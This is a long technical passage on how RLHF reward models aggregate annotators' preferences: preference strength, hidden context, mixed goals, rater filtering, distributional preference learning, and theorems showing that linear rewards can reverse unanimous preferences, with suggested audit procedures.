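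This step, together with removing pairs on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely, raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. Some of the discarded answers were surely mistakes, but a tester looking for strong minorities needs the individual answers from before this step.

Wang and colleagues also tried using preference strength to train reward models. One version of the loss multiplies the usual loss on each label by the strength of the preference, so a strong preference counts as up to three labels. Applied to individual labels in the 60/40 example, this version would give y 40 × 3 = 120 votes to z's 60, so y would get the higher score. Another version requires a larger score gap when the preference is stronger, but in the example it would still put z ahead by about 0.40, almost as much as the ordinary loss does.

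When trained from scratch, the version that multiplies the loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the other two scored 91.5. But the training data were cleaned averages, so this small improvement doesn't show whether multiplying the loss protects strong minorities.

#### Biases in ratings

Ratings have biases too. In the HelpSteer2 data, the second response had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, and comparisons had a similar imbalance. The order of presentation may have caused this, or the second response may have come from a stronger model more often. Agreement between ratings and comparisons can't rule out a bias that affects both.

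A scale with a maximum also limits how much a strong preference can count, much as the logistic curve does. In the earlier painkiller example, z is better than y by 0.43 points on average because the seventh annotator values z 9 points more than y. On a five-point scale with points of the same size, the largest possible difference is 4, so the average would favor y by 0.29 points.

People can also exaggerate once they know that how strongly they prefer a response counts. If everyone in the 60/40 example gave their preferred response the highest rating and the other the lowest, the ratings would contain no more information than the vote.

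A tester could discourage exaggeration by requiring annotators to give something up when they claim a strong preference. For example, annotators could divide a fixed number of points among many pairs, or say how much money would compensate them for receiving the other response. A fixed number of points gives everyone the same total influence, which understates the preferences of anyone who has a lot at stake on most pairs. Payments give more influence to people with more money. In the Pell Grant example, the students who most need the information could afford to offer the least for it.

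### Response times

The time annotators take to choose also gives some evidence of how strong their preferences are, since quick choices often reflect strong preferences. These times are easy to record, but they also depend on how fast each annotator reads and how long or difficult the responses are.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use response times despite these differences. The method groups comparisons that should be similar, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model so that faster choices tend to have larger score gaps. Training uses only the order within each group, so it doesn't matter if one annotator takes twice as long as another on every pair. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

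On artificial data with simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times at random, so it came from information in the times. But the simulated annotators all shared one set of utilities and differed only in speed and random error, so the experiment did not include a strong minority. It tested whether response times help a model learn a shared preference from less data.

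Their tests on language models measured the strength of a preference by agreement between annotators instead of time. That would not help with this reversal, because a 60–40 split would look like a weak preference for z when it combines a majority's weak preference for z with a minority's strong preference for y.

Decision times could still help a tester choose which pairs to collect ratings for. A pair is a good candidate if the people who chose y were unusually fast by their own standards and those who chose z were unusually slow. Converting seconds into units of utility would require another study to establish how the two are related.

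### Checking average differences on a subsample

Collecting preference strengths for every training pair would be expensive, but a tester can collect them for a sample and compare the results with the reward model's scores. The tester can use a random sample to estimate how common these reversals are. The tester can also add pairs with close votes, where reversals happen most easily, but should leave these extra pairs out when estimating the overall rate. If strengths run only from 1 to 3, a minority of 25% or less can never outweigh the majority, so lopsided votes need less attention.

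Every annotator rates both responses in each pair, in random order. The tester subtracts one response's rating from the other's, averages the differences over annotators and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average. The pair is a likely reversal if the interval excludes zero and the reward model gives a higher score to the response with the lower average rating.

In the 60/40 example, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.96. With 100 annotators and an observed average of 0.6 in favor of y, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. The whole interval is above zero, so a reward model that scores z higher has reversed the pair. With 20 annotators and the same average, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.5. It includes zero, so the tester can't tell whether the model has reversed the pair.

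Intervals from small panels can badly mislead when the minority is rare. Suppose 5% of people prefer y by 30 units and 95% prefer z by 1, so y is better by 0.55 on average. A random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from the 5%. All 20 differences would then be 1 in favor of z, and the interval would have zero width. If the tester can guess who has a lot at stake, such as low-income students in the Pell Grant example, it is safer to recruit extra people from that group and weight their answers by the group's share of the population.

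A test of many pairs will also produce some false alarms. If two responses are tied on average, a 95% interval still falls entirely on the wrong side of zero about 2.5% of the time. Among 1,000 tied pairs, about 25 would look like reversals, so a large test needs wider intervals or a second panel to confirm any reversals it finds.

The tester should also check whether the result holds when the ratings are rescaled, because people use rating scales differently. One option is to rescale each annotator's ratings as in the painkiller example, but this requires each annotator to have rated several other responses. If annotators have rated only y and z, rescaling turns every preference into the same full-scale difference, so averaging the ratings gives the same order as a majority vote.

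When a result depends on the scale, the tester can also measure strength of preference by having some of the same annotators repeat the comparison after a delay. Mixing it in with other pairs makes them less likely to remember it. If the minority rates y highly and also chooses it more consistently than the majority chooses z, the two measures together are better evidence of a strong minority than either is alone. If the measures disagree, the tester should report the order as uncertain.

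## When labels from different people and goals are pooled

Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the strength of an annotator's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility for a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. The win rate of response a over response b is the share of cases in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half.

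The hidden part can be the annotator's identity, the goal they judged by, a fact only they knew, or a random error. It is hidden only to the extent that the model can't predict it from the prompt and the responses.

### Labels collected for different goals

Developers usually want responses to be both helpful and harmless, and they may ask annotators to judge one goal at a time. Suppose a user asks for harmful instructions. Response j gives them, s politely refuses, and r gives worse instructions and insults the user. For each pair of responses, half of the labels are for helpfulness and half are for harmlessness.

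| Goal | Order |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | j, r, s |
| Harmlessness | s, j, r |

The direct vote between j and s is tied. But j beats r on both goals, while s beats r only on harmlessness, so their win rates against r are 100% and 50%, and the fit scores j above s. If the developer's policy is to rank responses to harmful requests by harmlessness, the reference order is s, j, r. The fit then reverses j and s even though every annotator followed the instructions.

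A different third response could have put s first. For example, a refusal with a long lecture might lose to s on both goals but beat j on harmlessness, which would give s the better record.

#### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested mixed goals on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Each item is a conversation with two possible final replies. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half.

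The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. All three started from Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. The researchers then used the reward models to score 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply.

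| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness scored the safe reply higher in all but 7 of the 187 pairs, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt. The combined model was nearly as good at picking the more helpful reply as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful reply higher in 47 of the 187 pairs.

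These figures come from data that the researchers altered to make the effect stronger. In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior, while most in the helpfulness half were innocent. Because the prompt usually indicated which goal applied, the goal was barely hidden from a model trained on both halves. The researchers therefore picked half the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel them according to the other goal. This also added noise, since GPT-3.5's labels matched the original annotators' labels 63% of the time when both used the same goal.

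The training schedule may also account for part of the gap. To keep the amount of training similar, the single-goal models went through their labels twice and the combined model only once. The combined model therefore had fewer passes over the harmlessness labels than the harmlessness-only model, which outperformed it.

The experiment shows that mixing goals can make a reward model prefer harmful replies when the prompt doesn't reveal the goal. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary data, and its models are now several generations old. Anyone repeating it with current models should train one on the original data and another on the relabelled data, because comparing them would show how much the prompt reveals about the goal.

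Annotators can also have different goals when they all receive the same instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

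### Different annotators for different pairs

Pooling can reverse the order of two responses even when all annotators agree on how much each response is worth. Suppose a is worth 1.2, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0. The groups of annotators differ only in their sharpness (β) and in which pair they label.

| Pair | Annotators | Sharpness β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | average | 1 | 55% |
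| a over c | careless | 0.4 | 62% |
| b over c | careful | 3 | 95% |

If each of the three pairs has the same number of labels, a wins 58% of its comparisons and b wins 70%. The free-score fit assigns about 1.13 to a, about 1.48 to b and 0 to c, so b ranks first although nobody thinks it is better than a. This happens because the careless annotators made a look only slightly better than c, while the careful ones made b look much better than c.

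An earlier section showed that if each person's ranking is consistent and everyone prefers one response to another, the fit always ranks the preferred response higher. That result assumes that people choose without error and that the same mix of people labels every pair, but neither condition holds here.

This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison comes out one way within every group and the other way when the groups are pooled. The table shows how often each group would choose a or b over c if it labelled both pairs:

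| Annotators | a over c | b over c |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 62% | 60% |
| Careful | 97% | 95% |
| Labels in the dataset | 62% | 95% |

Each group finds it slightly easier to tell a from c than b from c. The opposite appears true in the dataset because one figure comes from the first row and the other from the second.

The fit can put b first even when both groups label both pairs. Suppose the careless group supplies a share s of the labels comparing a with c, and the careful group supplies the same share of the labels comparing b with c. The fit puts b first once s exceeds about 67%.

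If the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, with equal numbers from the three groups, the expected win rates are 57% for a over b, 79% for a over c and 76% for b over c, and the fit ranks a first. Random assignment ranks a first for any mix of sharpness, because each annotator is at least as likely to choose a over c as b over c, and averaging over the same mix of annotators preserves that order.

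#### When users write their own prompts

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of causal inference. The texts an annotator sees are the treatment, like the drug in a medical trial, and the label is the outcome. The developer can learn what people would choose only if the texts people see are unrelated to how they would label any given pair, a condition called unconfoundedness.

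That condition easily fails when people rate answers to their own questions. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about more specialized topics than other users do, so they see more technical answers. They also like technical answers more than others do.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of users are experts, but they write 80% of the specialized questions. If 90% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer, it wins 78% of the labels on these questions, although only 42% of all users would choose it. The labels give the correct order if the tester wants the preferences of the people who ask such questions, but they reverse it if the tester wants the preferences of all users.

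A developer who has recorded which users are experts can correct for this by estimating each group's win rate separately and weighting it by the group's share of the population. But this requires overlap, meaning that every kind of annotator has some chance of seeing every kind of text. The example with careless and careful annotators has no overlap, so reweighting the existing labels would not help.

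#### Estimating reliability

Another approach is to estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores, using the methods from the opening section. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* proves that such a method gives more precise scores than treating all annotators alike when they differ in reliability and share the same underlying scores.

With unlimited labels, this method would rank a, b and c correctly in the example, because all three win rates are on the correct side of 50%. A win rate above 50% means that the winner has the higher score, however reliable the annotators are. The method still couldn't determine how large the gaps between scores are, because a 62% win rate could come from a careless group and a large gap or from a careful group and a small one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025)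 also estimates scores and reliabilities together, and derives confidence intervals that a tester could use to tell a real difference in scores from a near-tie.

### Merging labels before training

When several people label the same pair, a developer can take a majority vote and train on the winner alone. Every win rate then becomes 100% or 0%. Since the free-score fit follows the Borda score, it now ranks each response by the share of the others that it beats. (As before, a small penalty keeps the scores finite.)

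This is the Copeland order. A response's Copeland score is the number of responses it beats in direct majority votes minus the number it loses to. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, a beats both other responses and scores 2, b scores 0 and c scores −2. Merging the labels therefore undoes the reversal. Copeland gives the majority order whenever one exists and annotators have compared every pair.

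Merging the labels discards the vote margins, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. Whether that is acceptable again depends on the reference order. In the painkiller example, merging moves x into first place, which removes the only reversal of the majority order. But average utility ranks the responses z, y, x, and merging raises the number of reversals of that order from two to three.

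Merging also works less well with the small panels that developers can afford. Suppose a dataset contains many prompts like the three-response example, each pair has its own random panel, and the network averages over them. The merged win rates are then:

| Labels per pair | a over b | a over c | b over c | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 90% | b |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 97% | b |
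| 5 | 68% | 68% | 99% | a |

Merging three labels per pair makes a beat b and c more often, but it also makes b beat c more often, and b stays first. a moves ahead only with five labels per pair.

#### Keeping one winner per prompt

Some datasets keep only the best response to each prompt. *Hidden Consensus* shows how this can leave out another reasonable answer. The study's 20 participants all came from Malaysia, where a question about the year of independence has two reasonable answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The answer a person accepts depends on which event they have in mind, and the label doesn't record that.

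Each prompt had one response from each of three language models, labelled A, B and C. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked.

| Response | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where at least two of three people accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

The change of order between A and B is weak evidence by itself. B leads by only one prompt in the second column, and A's lead of 21 could easily be due to ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses tied for first place, so the winner was chosen arbitrarily.

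Most participants accepted C on about two thirds of the prompts, yet it was the single winner on only 13%. If a developer labeled each winner as preferred to the other two responses, C would appear in the training data mostly as a loser. The study didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't show how much these labels would change the scores.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers also drop annotators who seem unreliable. This can change the order of two responses if the dropped annotators' preferences differ from those of the rest.

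Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

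The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the inconsistent half. Splitting the raters in half at random would also change some verdicts, so a fair test of a filter should compare it with removing the same number of raters at random.

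Ghafouri and colleagues take a high ratio as a sign that people may not have real opinions on the question. But it could also reflect a stable opinion that doesn't follow the themes. For example, someone who thinks a curious question about self-harm is harmless but a request for encouragement is very harmful will give widely varying ratings within one theme. If such people also tend to be more permissive, the filter removes their point of view along with the noise. The study leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model. Its data are ratings of prompts, so it doesn't show how often a filter would reverse the order of two responses.

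Repeating questions measures consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

Even this kind of filter can be biased, because people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often. In the 60/40 example from the last section, the majority has the weaker preference. Suppose β = 1, everyone compares the two responses twice, and the developer drops anyone whose two answers differ. That removes 39% of the majority but only 9% of the minority, which leaves the two groups almost equal in size. A tester who wants the majority order should therefore screen annotators using questions with clear answers, rather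 than the pairs being tested.

### Checking for hidden context

The simplest precaution is to store the annotator, the instructions and the date with every label, and to keep the individual labels after merging or filtering them. Without these records, a tester can't separate the groups later.

The tester should also count how many labels each person gave. If 60 people prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a, but the 40 each give twice as many labels, 57% of the labels favor b. In Lin and Brown's unbalanced data for a simulated running task, most labels came from people who wanted a low speed, and the learned reward overrated slow runs.

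#### Refitting by group and randomizing

With these records, the tester can fit free scores separately for each goal or group of annotators and compare them with the pooled fit. If every group's fit ranks a above b but the pooled fit ranks b above a, the pooling caused the reversal. If the groups disagree, the tester needs the reference order to decide which group's ranking should prevail, as with the harmful request above.

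This works only if each group has labelled all the relevant pairs. In the example with careless and careful annotators, each group labelled only one pair, so the tester would have to collect new labels. A sample of pairs is enough, provided the tester assigns annotators to them at random. The win rate of a over c would then rise from 62% to about 79%, which would show that the original figure depended on who did the labelling.

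Randomizing doesn't remove differences in taste. In the original three-response example, the same population judges every pair, and the fit still puts b first. Randomizing can also lower label quality if people judge answers to questions they don't understand.

#### Distributional preference learning

When nobody recorded the hidden variable, a tester can look for its effects with distributional preference learning, a method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. The reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The loss on a label that prefers a to b is

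loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The value of Φ here is the probability that a random draw from a's range is higher than a random draw from b's.

Suppose a's mean is 1 point higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. The loss is 0.08 when a wins and 2.54 when it loses. If both standard deviations are 2, the model predicts 64%, and the losses are 0.45 and 1.02. A larger standard deviation therefore raises the loss slightly on labels that fit the means and reduces it a lot on those that don't, so the model learns larger standard deviations for responses whose results can't be predicted from the means.

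In the three-response example, means of 13.1, 0.9 and 0 and standard deviations of 50, 0.5 and 0.5 give win rates within half a percentage point of the real ones. The method ranks response a first and gives it by far the largest standard deviation, which is correct because a is worth 10 to some people and nothing to others.

To summarize the spread over a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses:

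r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

If the model learned the true utilities in the three-response example, the means would be 6, 2.8 and 2, with a variance of about 3.0. The variances within the responses would be 24, 0.36 and 0, averaging 8.1. So r² would be 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.1), or 0.27, and the remaining 73% of the variation would come from hidden context.

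On the data from the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, r² fell when the goals were mixed:

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², ten fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The last column shows results for the version that spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced values. Its r² values are all lower, perhaps because its training includes a small bonus for spreading the probability out. A value of 0.53 appears for mixed goals in one column and for a single goal in the other, so there is no fixed threshold for a worrying r². The tester has to compare values from the same version of the method on similar responses, because r² also falls when responses are closer in quality, even if people disagree no more.

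A low r² doesn't show what the hidden context is, or even that people disagree. In the earlier example, everyone values a, b and c at 1.2, 1 and 0, but means of 4.06, 2.36 and 0 with standard deviations of 13.5, 1 and 1 reproduce the win rates of 55%, 62% and 95%. The resulting r² is only 0.04, which suggests very large disagreement about a, but the real cause is that careless people labelled one of its pairs.

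A low r² doesn't show that any pair is reversed, and reversals can occur even when r² is high, because it is an average that a few disputed responses barely affect. Ranking responses by their learned means doesn't reliably correct reversals either. The means give the right order in both small examples, but in the jailbreak test the mean-and-variance model's means favored the harmful reply in 30.5% of pairs, slightly more than the ordinary combined model's scores did. Reducing that figure required using the whole range of utilities more cautiously, which a later section covers.

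The method is most useful for choosing which responses to examine. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the largest spreads before deploying a model. A tester can add those responses to the audit panel, have randomly assigned annotators compare them, and record the goal each annotator was judging by.

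## When the reward model reverses what the data say

All the reversals so far can happen even when every response has its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many responses share, which can cause further reversals. If each annotator is consistent, the same people judge every pair, and all of them prefer y to z, then fitting a separate score to each response always scores y higher, but a reward model with shared features can still score z higher.

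### The linear reward model

The simplest model of this kind describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and adds them up after multiplying each by a weight:

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights, the only part that training changes. A developer gets a linear reward model by freezing a language model, using its final internal state as the features, and training a linear layer on top.

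Ge, Micha and five coauthors prove that such a model can violate unanimity. Their theorem covers any loss that depends on the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's, if it meets two conditions. The loss must be lower at some point than it is at zero, and it must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses all meet both conditions. For every such loss, there is a set of responses and a population in which everyone prefers response y to response z but the fitted reward ranks z higher.

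### An example with two features

This example uses the Bradley-Terry loss and the layout from the proof. Two thirds of annotators value a response at its first feature plus four times its second. The other third value it at the negative of its first feature.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.92 |
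| a′ | 1.8 | 1 | 5.8 | −1.8 | 0.85 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.56 |
| b′ | 0.8 | 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 0.49 |
| y | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone values y at 0.2 and z at 0. If all annotators compare all 15 pairs without errors, the fitted weights are about 0.365 and 0.194, and y scores below z. The model predicts that y beats z 49% of the time, although y wins every vote.

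We can see why by plotting the responses as points, with the first feature on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. A set of weights is then an arrow, and a response scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. The larger group's arrow points steeply up and slightly right, at 76 degrees from the horizontal, and the smaller group's points directly left, at 180 degrees. Since y is slightly above and to the left of z, any arrow between 63 and 243 degrees puts y ahead, as both groups' arrows do. The fitted arrow points at 28 degrees, which is outside the range between the two groups' arrows, and it puts z ahead.

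The arrow points there because of the other 14 pairs. The vote on each of them splits two to one, which a score gap of 0.69 would match exactly. Responses a and b differ by 1 in the first feature only, so the gap between them is θ₁. Responses b and z differ by 1 in both features, so that gap is θ₁ + θ₂. To put y above z, θ₂ would have to be more than twice θ₁, and the gap between b and z would then be more than three times the gap between a and b. Gaps that unequal would fit the divided votes worse. They would also improve the fit to the unanimous pair only slightly, because y and z have such similar features that even a large change in the weights barely changes the gap between their scores.

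Each annotator's values are an exact linear function of the features, so the features capture them fully. A reward model with the larger group's weights would reproduce every majority vote, including the unanimous one. Any weighted average of the two groups' weights would also score y above z. The linear model can therefore rank the two responses correctly, but the weights that minimize the loss score z above y. The best weights that score y at least as high as z have a loss only about 0.2% higher, so a developer watching the training loss would be unlikely to notice the difference.

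For the general proof, Micha and coauthors start with only a, b and z. The Bradley-Terry fit to these three gives the second feature a weight of exactly 0, so the arrow points directly right. Placing an exact copy on top of each response leaves the best weights unchanged, because it repeats every comparison four times and adds only pairs that always tie. Moving the copies slightly changes the weights only slightly. The copy of z can therefore move left and up, to a position that everyone prefers, while the arrow still points mostly right. (The paper gives the larger group equal weights on both features, which would make that group prefer z. A larger weight on the second feature, as in the table, corrects this.)

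The same construction also makes the reward model violate the majority order. If the developer replaces each pair's labels with the majority winner before fitting, the linear model recovers the majority order whenever it can represent that order. But no method that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences, because a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote give the same winner.

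### Richer reward models

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes the weights as a limited budget. In an example with a single annotator and a cap on the overall size of the weights, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the feature that separates two distant responses. It then gets a close pair wrong because that pair depends on another feature. With several annotators, disagreement keeps the weights small without an explicit cap, because a large score gap in either direction raises the loss on a pair they disagree about.

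Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards, which can use squares and products of features as well as the features themselves. For polynomials of degree d, their example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The annotators in it are still very simple, since two thirds care only about the first feature and the rest only about the second.

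They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, if the weights have a maximum size. The result holds for any fixed width of two or more units, and the number of responses in the example grows roughly as the cube of the width.

These theorems show that for each size of model there is some dataset on which it fails, but a larger model may not fail on that dataset. With a fixed set of responses, a large enough polynomial or network can give each response its own score, and the fit then satisfies unanimity.

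The theorems may matter most when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, take the place of human annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of people rarely agrees completely, but with only two or three principles, one response is often better than another on all of them. The reward model could still give a higher score to the response that is less helpful and more toxic.

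### When training also changes the features

In many reward models, training changes the whole network, not only its final layer. The linear theorem doesn't cover this, and Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case. Hollender and Kraiczy study networks with a trainable hidden layer, but that layer is small and its inputs are two fixed features. None of these proofs covers a large language model fine-tuned end to end.

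Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that even a linear reward with d features can put up to d + 1 responses in any order, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. With 4,000 features, such a model could effectively give each of ten responses to one prompt any score. It is restricted because it uses the same weights for every prompt, and a dataset with 100,000 prompts and two responses to each has 200,000 responses, far more than the number of features.

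A large network could still memorize all the labels if trained long enough. Developers try to avoid this because the network must score new responses, which it can only do by relying on what responses have in common. The mechanism behind the linear example therefore still applies, but only measurement can show how often it reverses a unanimous preference.

#### Do richer features make aggregation harder?

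Better features might also have a cost. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from a reward model's excess loss, which is how much its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every win rate. They split this into two parts:

- **Embedding loss** comes from treating different responses as the same. If two responses have identical features, they must get identical scores.
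- **Agreement cost** comes from win rates that no set of scores can match, even after the model has told the responses apart.

In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the model gives them the same score, even though voters preferred one to the other. If the features distinguish all three, the model could give each its own score, but no set of scores can match all three votes.

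They prove a lower bound on the excess loss with one term for each part. As the features become more detailed, the embedding term never rises, while a lower limit on the cycle term never falls. More detailed features don't make the best possible fit worse if they include all the information in the coarse ones, because the developer can still build any reward that the coarse features allowed. In the three-response example, the lowest possible excess loss is about 0.038 with either set of features, and only its label changes, from embedding loss to agreement cost.

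Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. As the features became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detail can't worsen the best possible fit, so imperfect fitting may explain why total loss rose beyond that level. The experiments didn't count reversals, so they don't show that more detailed features put more pairs in the wrong order.

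The paper also warns that training the features and the reward together won't necessarily find the best balance. The proof shows that if a developer repeatedly retrains the reward model and shifts the responses towards high scores, the process can settle only where every remaining response has the same score. We can infer little from this about a single ordinary training run in which the features also change.

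### One pair per prompt

The Borda theorem assumes that annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, but many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt and one label per pair. A free-score fit to such data would be useless because nothing would connect one pair to another, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between each winner and loser grew without limit.

Sun and colleagues compare this with what is needed to estimate each response's score separately. Estimating N such scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 200,000 responses, that is about 2.4 million, ignoring constant factors, while a dataset with one pair per prompt has only 100,000. A reward model can work with fewer comparisons because it predicts scores from features, as a sports analyst might predict a new team's results from its players and budget.

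Third responses still matter, but their effect comes through similar responses to other prompts. Suppose a, b and c are now three styles of answer, with the usual win rates of 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c, and 90% for b over c. Annotators compare only a with b on coding prompts, only a with c on health prompts, and only b with c on travel prompts. Each kind of prompt supplies a third of the labels.

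If the network scores only the style, these labels have the same effect as those in the original three-response example, and it scores b above a on coding prompts. But 60% of people prefer a on those prompts, and no coding prompt in the dataset has an answer in style c. If the network learns separate preferences for each kind of prompt, it correctly scores a above b on coding prompts.

A real network will be somewhere in between, sharing some of what it learns across prompts, so the Borda theorem applies only approximately. The relevant opponents are all the responses that the network treats as similar to those the annotators compared, and their weights depend on both the network and the dataset. A tester can look for this effect by retraining the model without the health and travel prompts and checking whether the order of responses to coding prompts changes.

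#### Learning the right order

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn accurate win rates even if each response appears in only one comparison. They assume that there is one true reward, that it changes smoothly with the features, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, aggregation can't cause a reversal, so the theorem covers only errors from too little data.

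The guarantee is also weak when there are many features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and s measures how smooth the reward is. If s is 2 and d is 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With thousands of features, the number needed would be impossibly large. Reward models that work well in practice must rely on simpler patterns in the data than the theorem assumes.

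Order consistency, the same paper's term, means ranking responses in the same order as the true reward. The Bradley-Terry fit is one way to achieve it. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison and use the classifier's output as the score.

But when annotators disagree, there may be no single true reward to be consistent with. The classifier then learns each response's overall win rate, which is its Borda score when all responses face the same mix of opponents. It therefore also ranks b first in the three-response example, so switching to a classifier doesn't remove the reversal.

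#### Comparisons across prompts

Because the network predicts scores from features, annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and they argue that comparing across prompts can make the labels more useful. They tested different pairings as part of more than 12,000 experimental runs, with six language models and two datasets.

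These comparisons give the model information that ordinary labels lack. Ordinary labels compare responses to the same prompt, and only score differences affect the loss, so these labels can't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

But a developer who only wants to rank answers to the same prompt doesn't need that information. Comparisons across prompts also add many more third responses, so the order of two answers y and z to the same question depends partly on how each fares against answers to unrelated questions. An annotator who prefers easy topics to hard ones may judge the prompt more than the answer. A tester whose data includes comparisons across prompts should therefore retrain without them and count how many pairs within a prompt change order.

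### Checking unanimous pairs

Pairs on which everyone agrees are a good test of the reward model because they avoid most disputes about the reference order. The tester collects pairs that the model hasn't seen and in which every member of a panel prefers the same response, then counts how often the model scores the other response higher. Including some unanimous pairs from the training data can show whether the model failed to fit labels it was trained on.

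A small panel can, by chance, unanimously choose the less popular response. If 60% of a population prefers y to z, about one in nine unanimous five-person panels will choose z. The tester should therefore show the pair to a second panel before counting an error.

The number of pairs limits how precise the rate can be. If the model reverses 11 of 500 unanimous pairs, the rate is 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.9%.

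#### A published error rate

Few published studies report how often a reward model contradicts unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues measured this rate using data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial, they sampled 500 groups, represented the 2,000 statements with 768 features from a small frozen language model, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted reward contradicted 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

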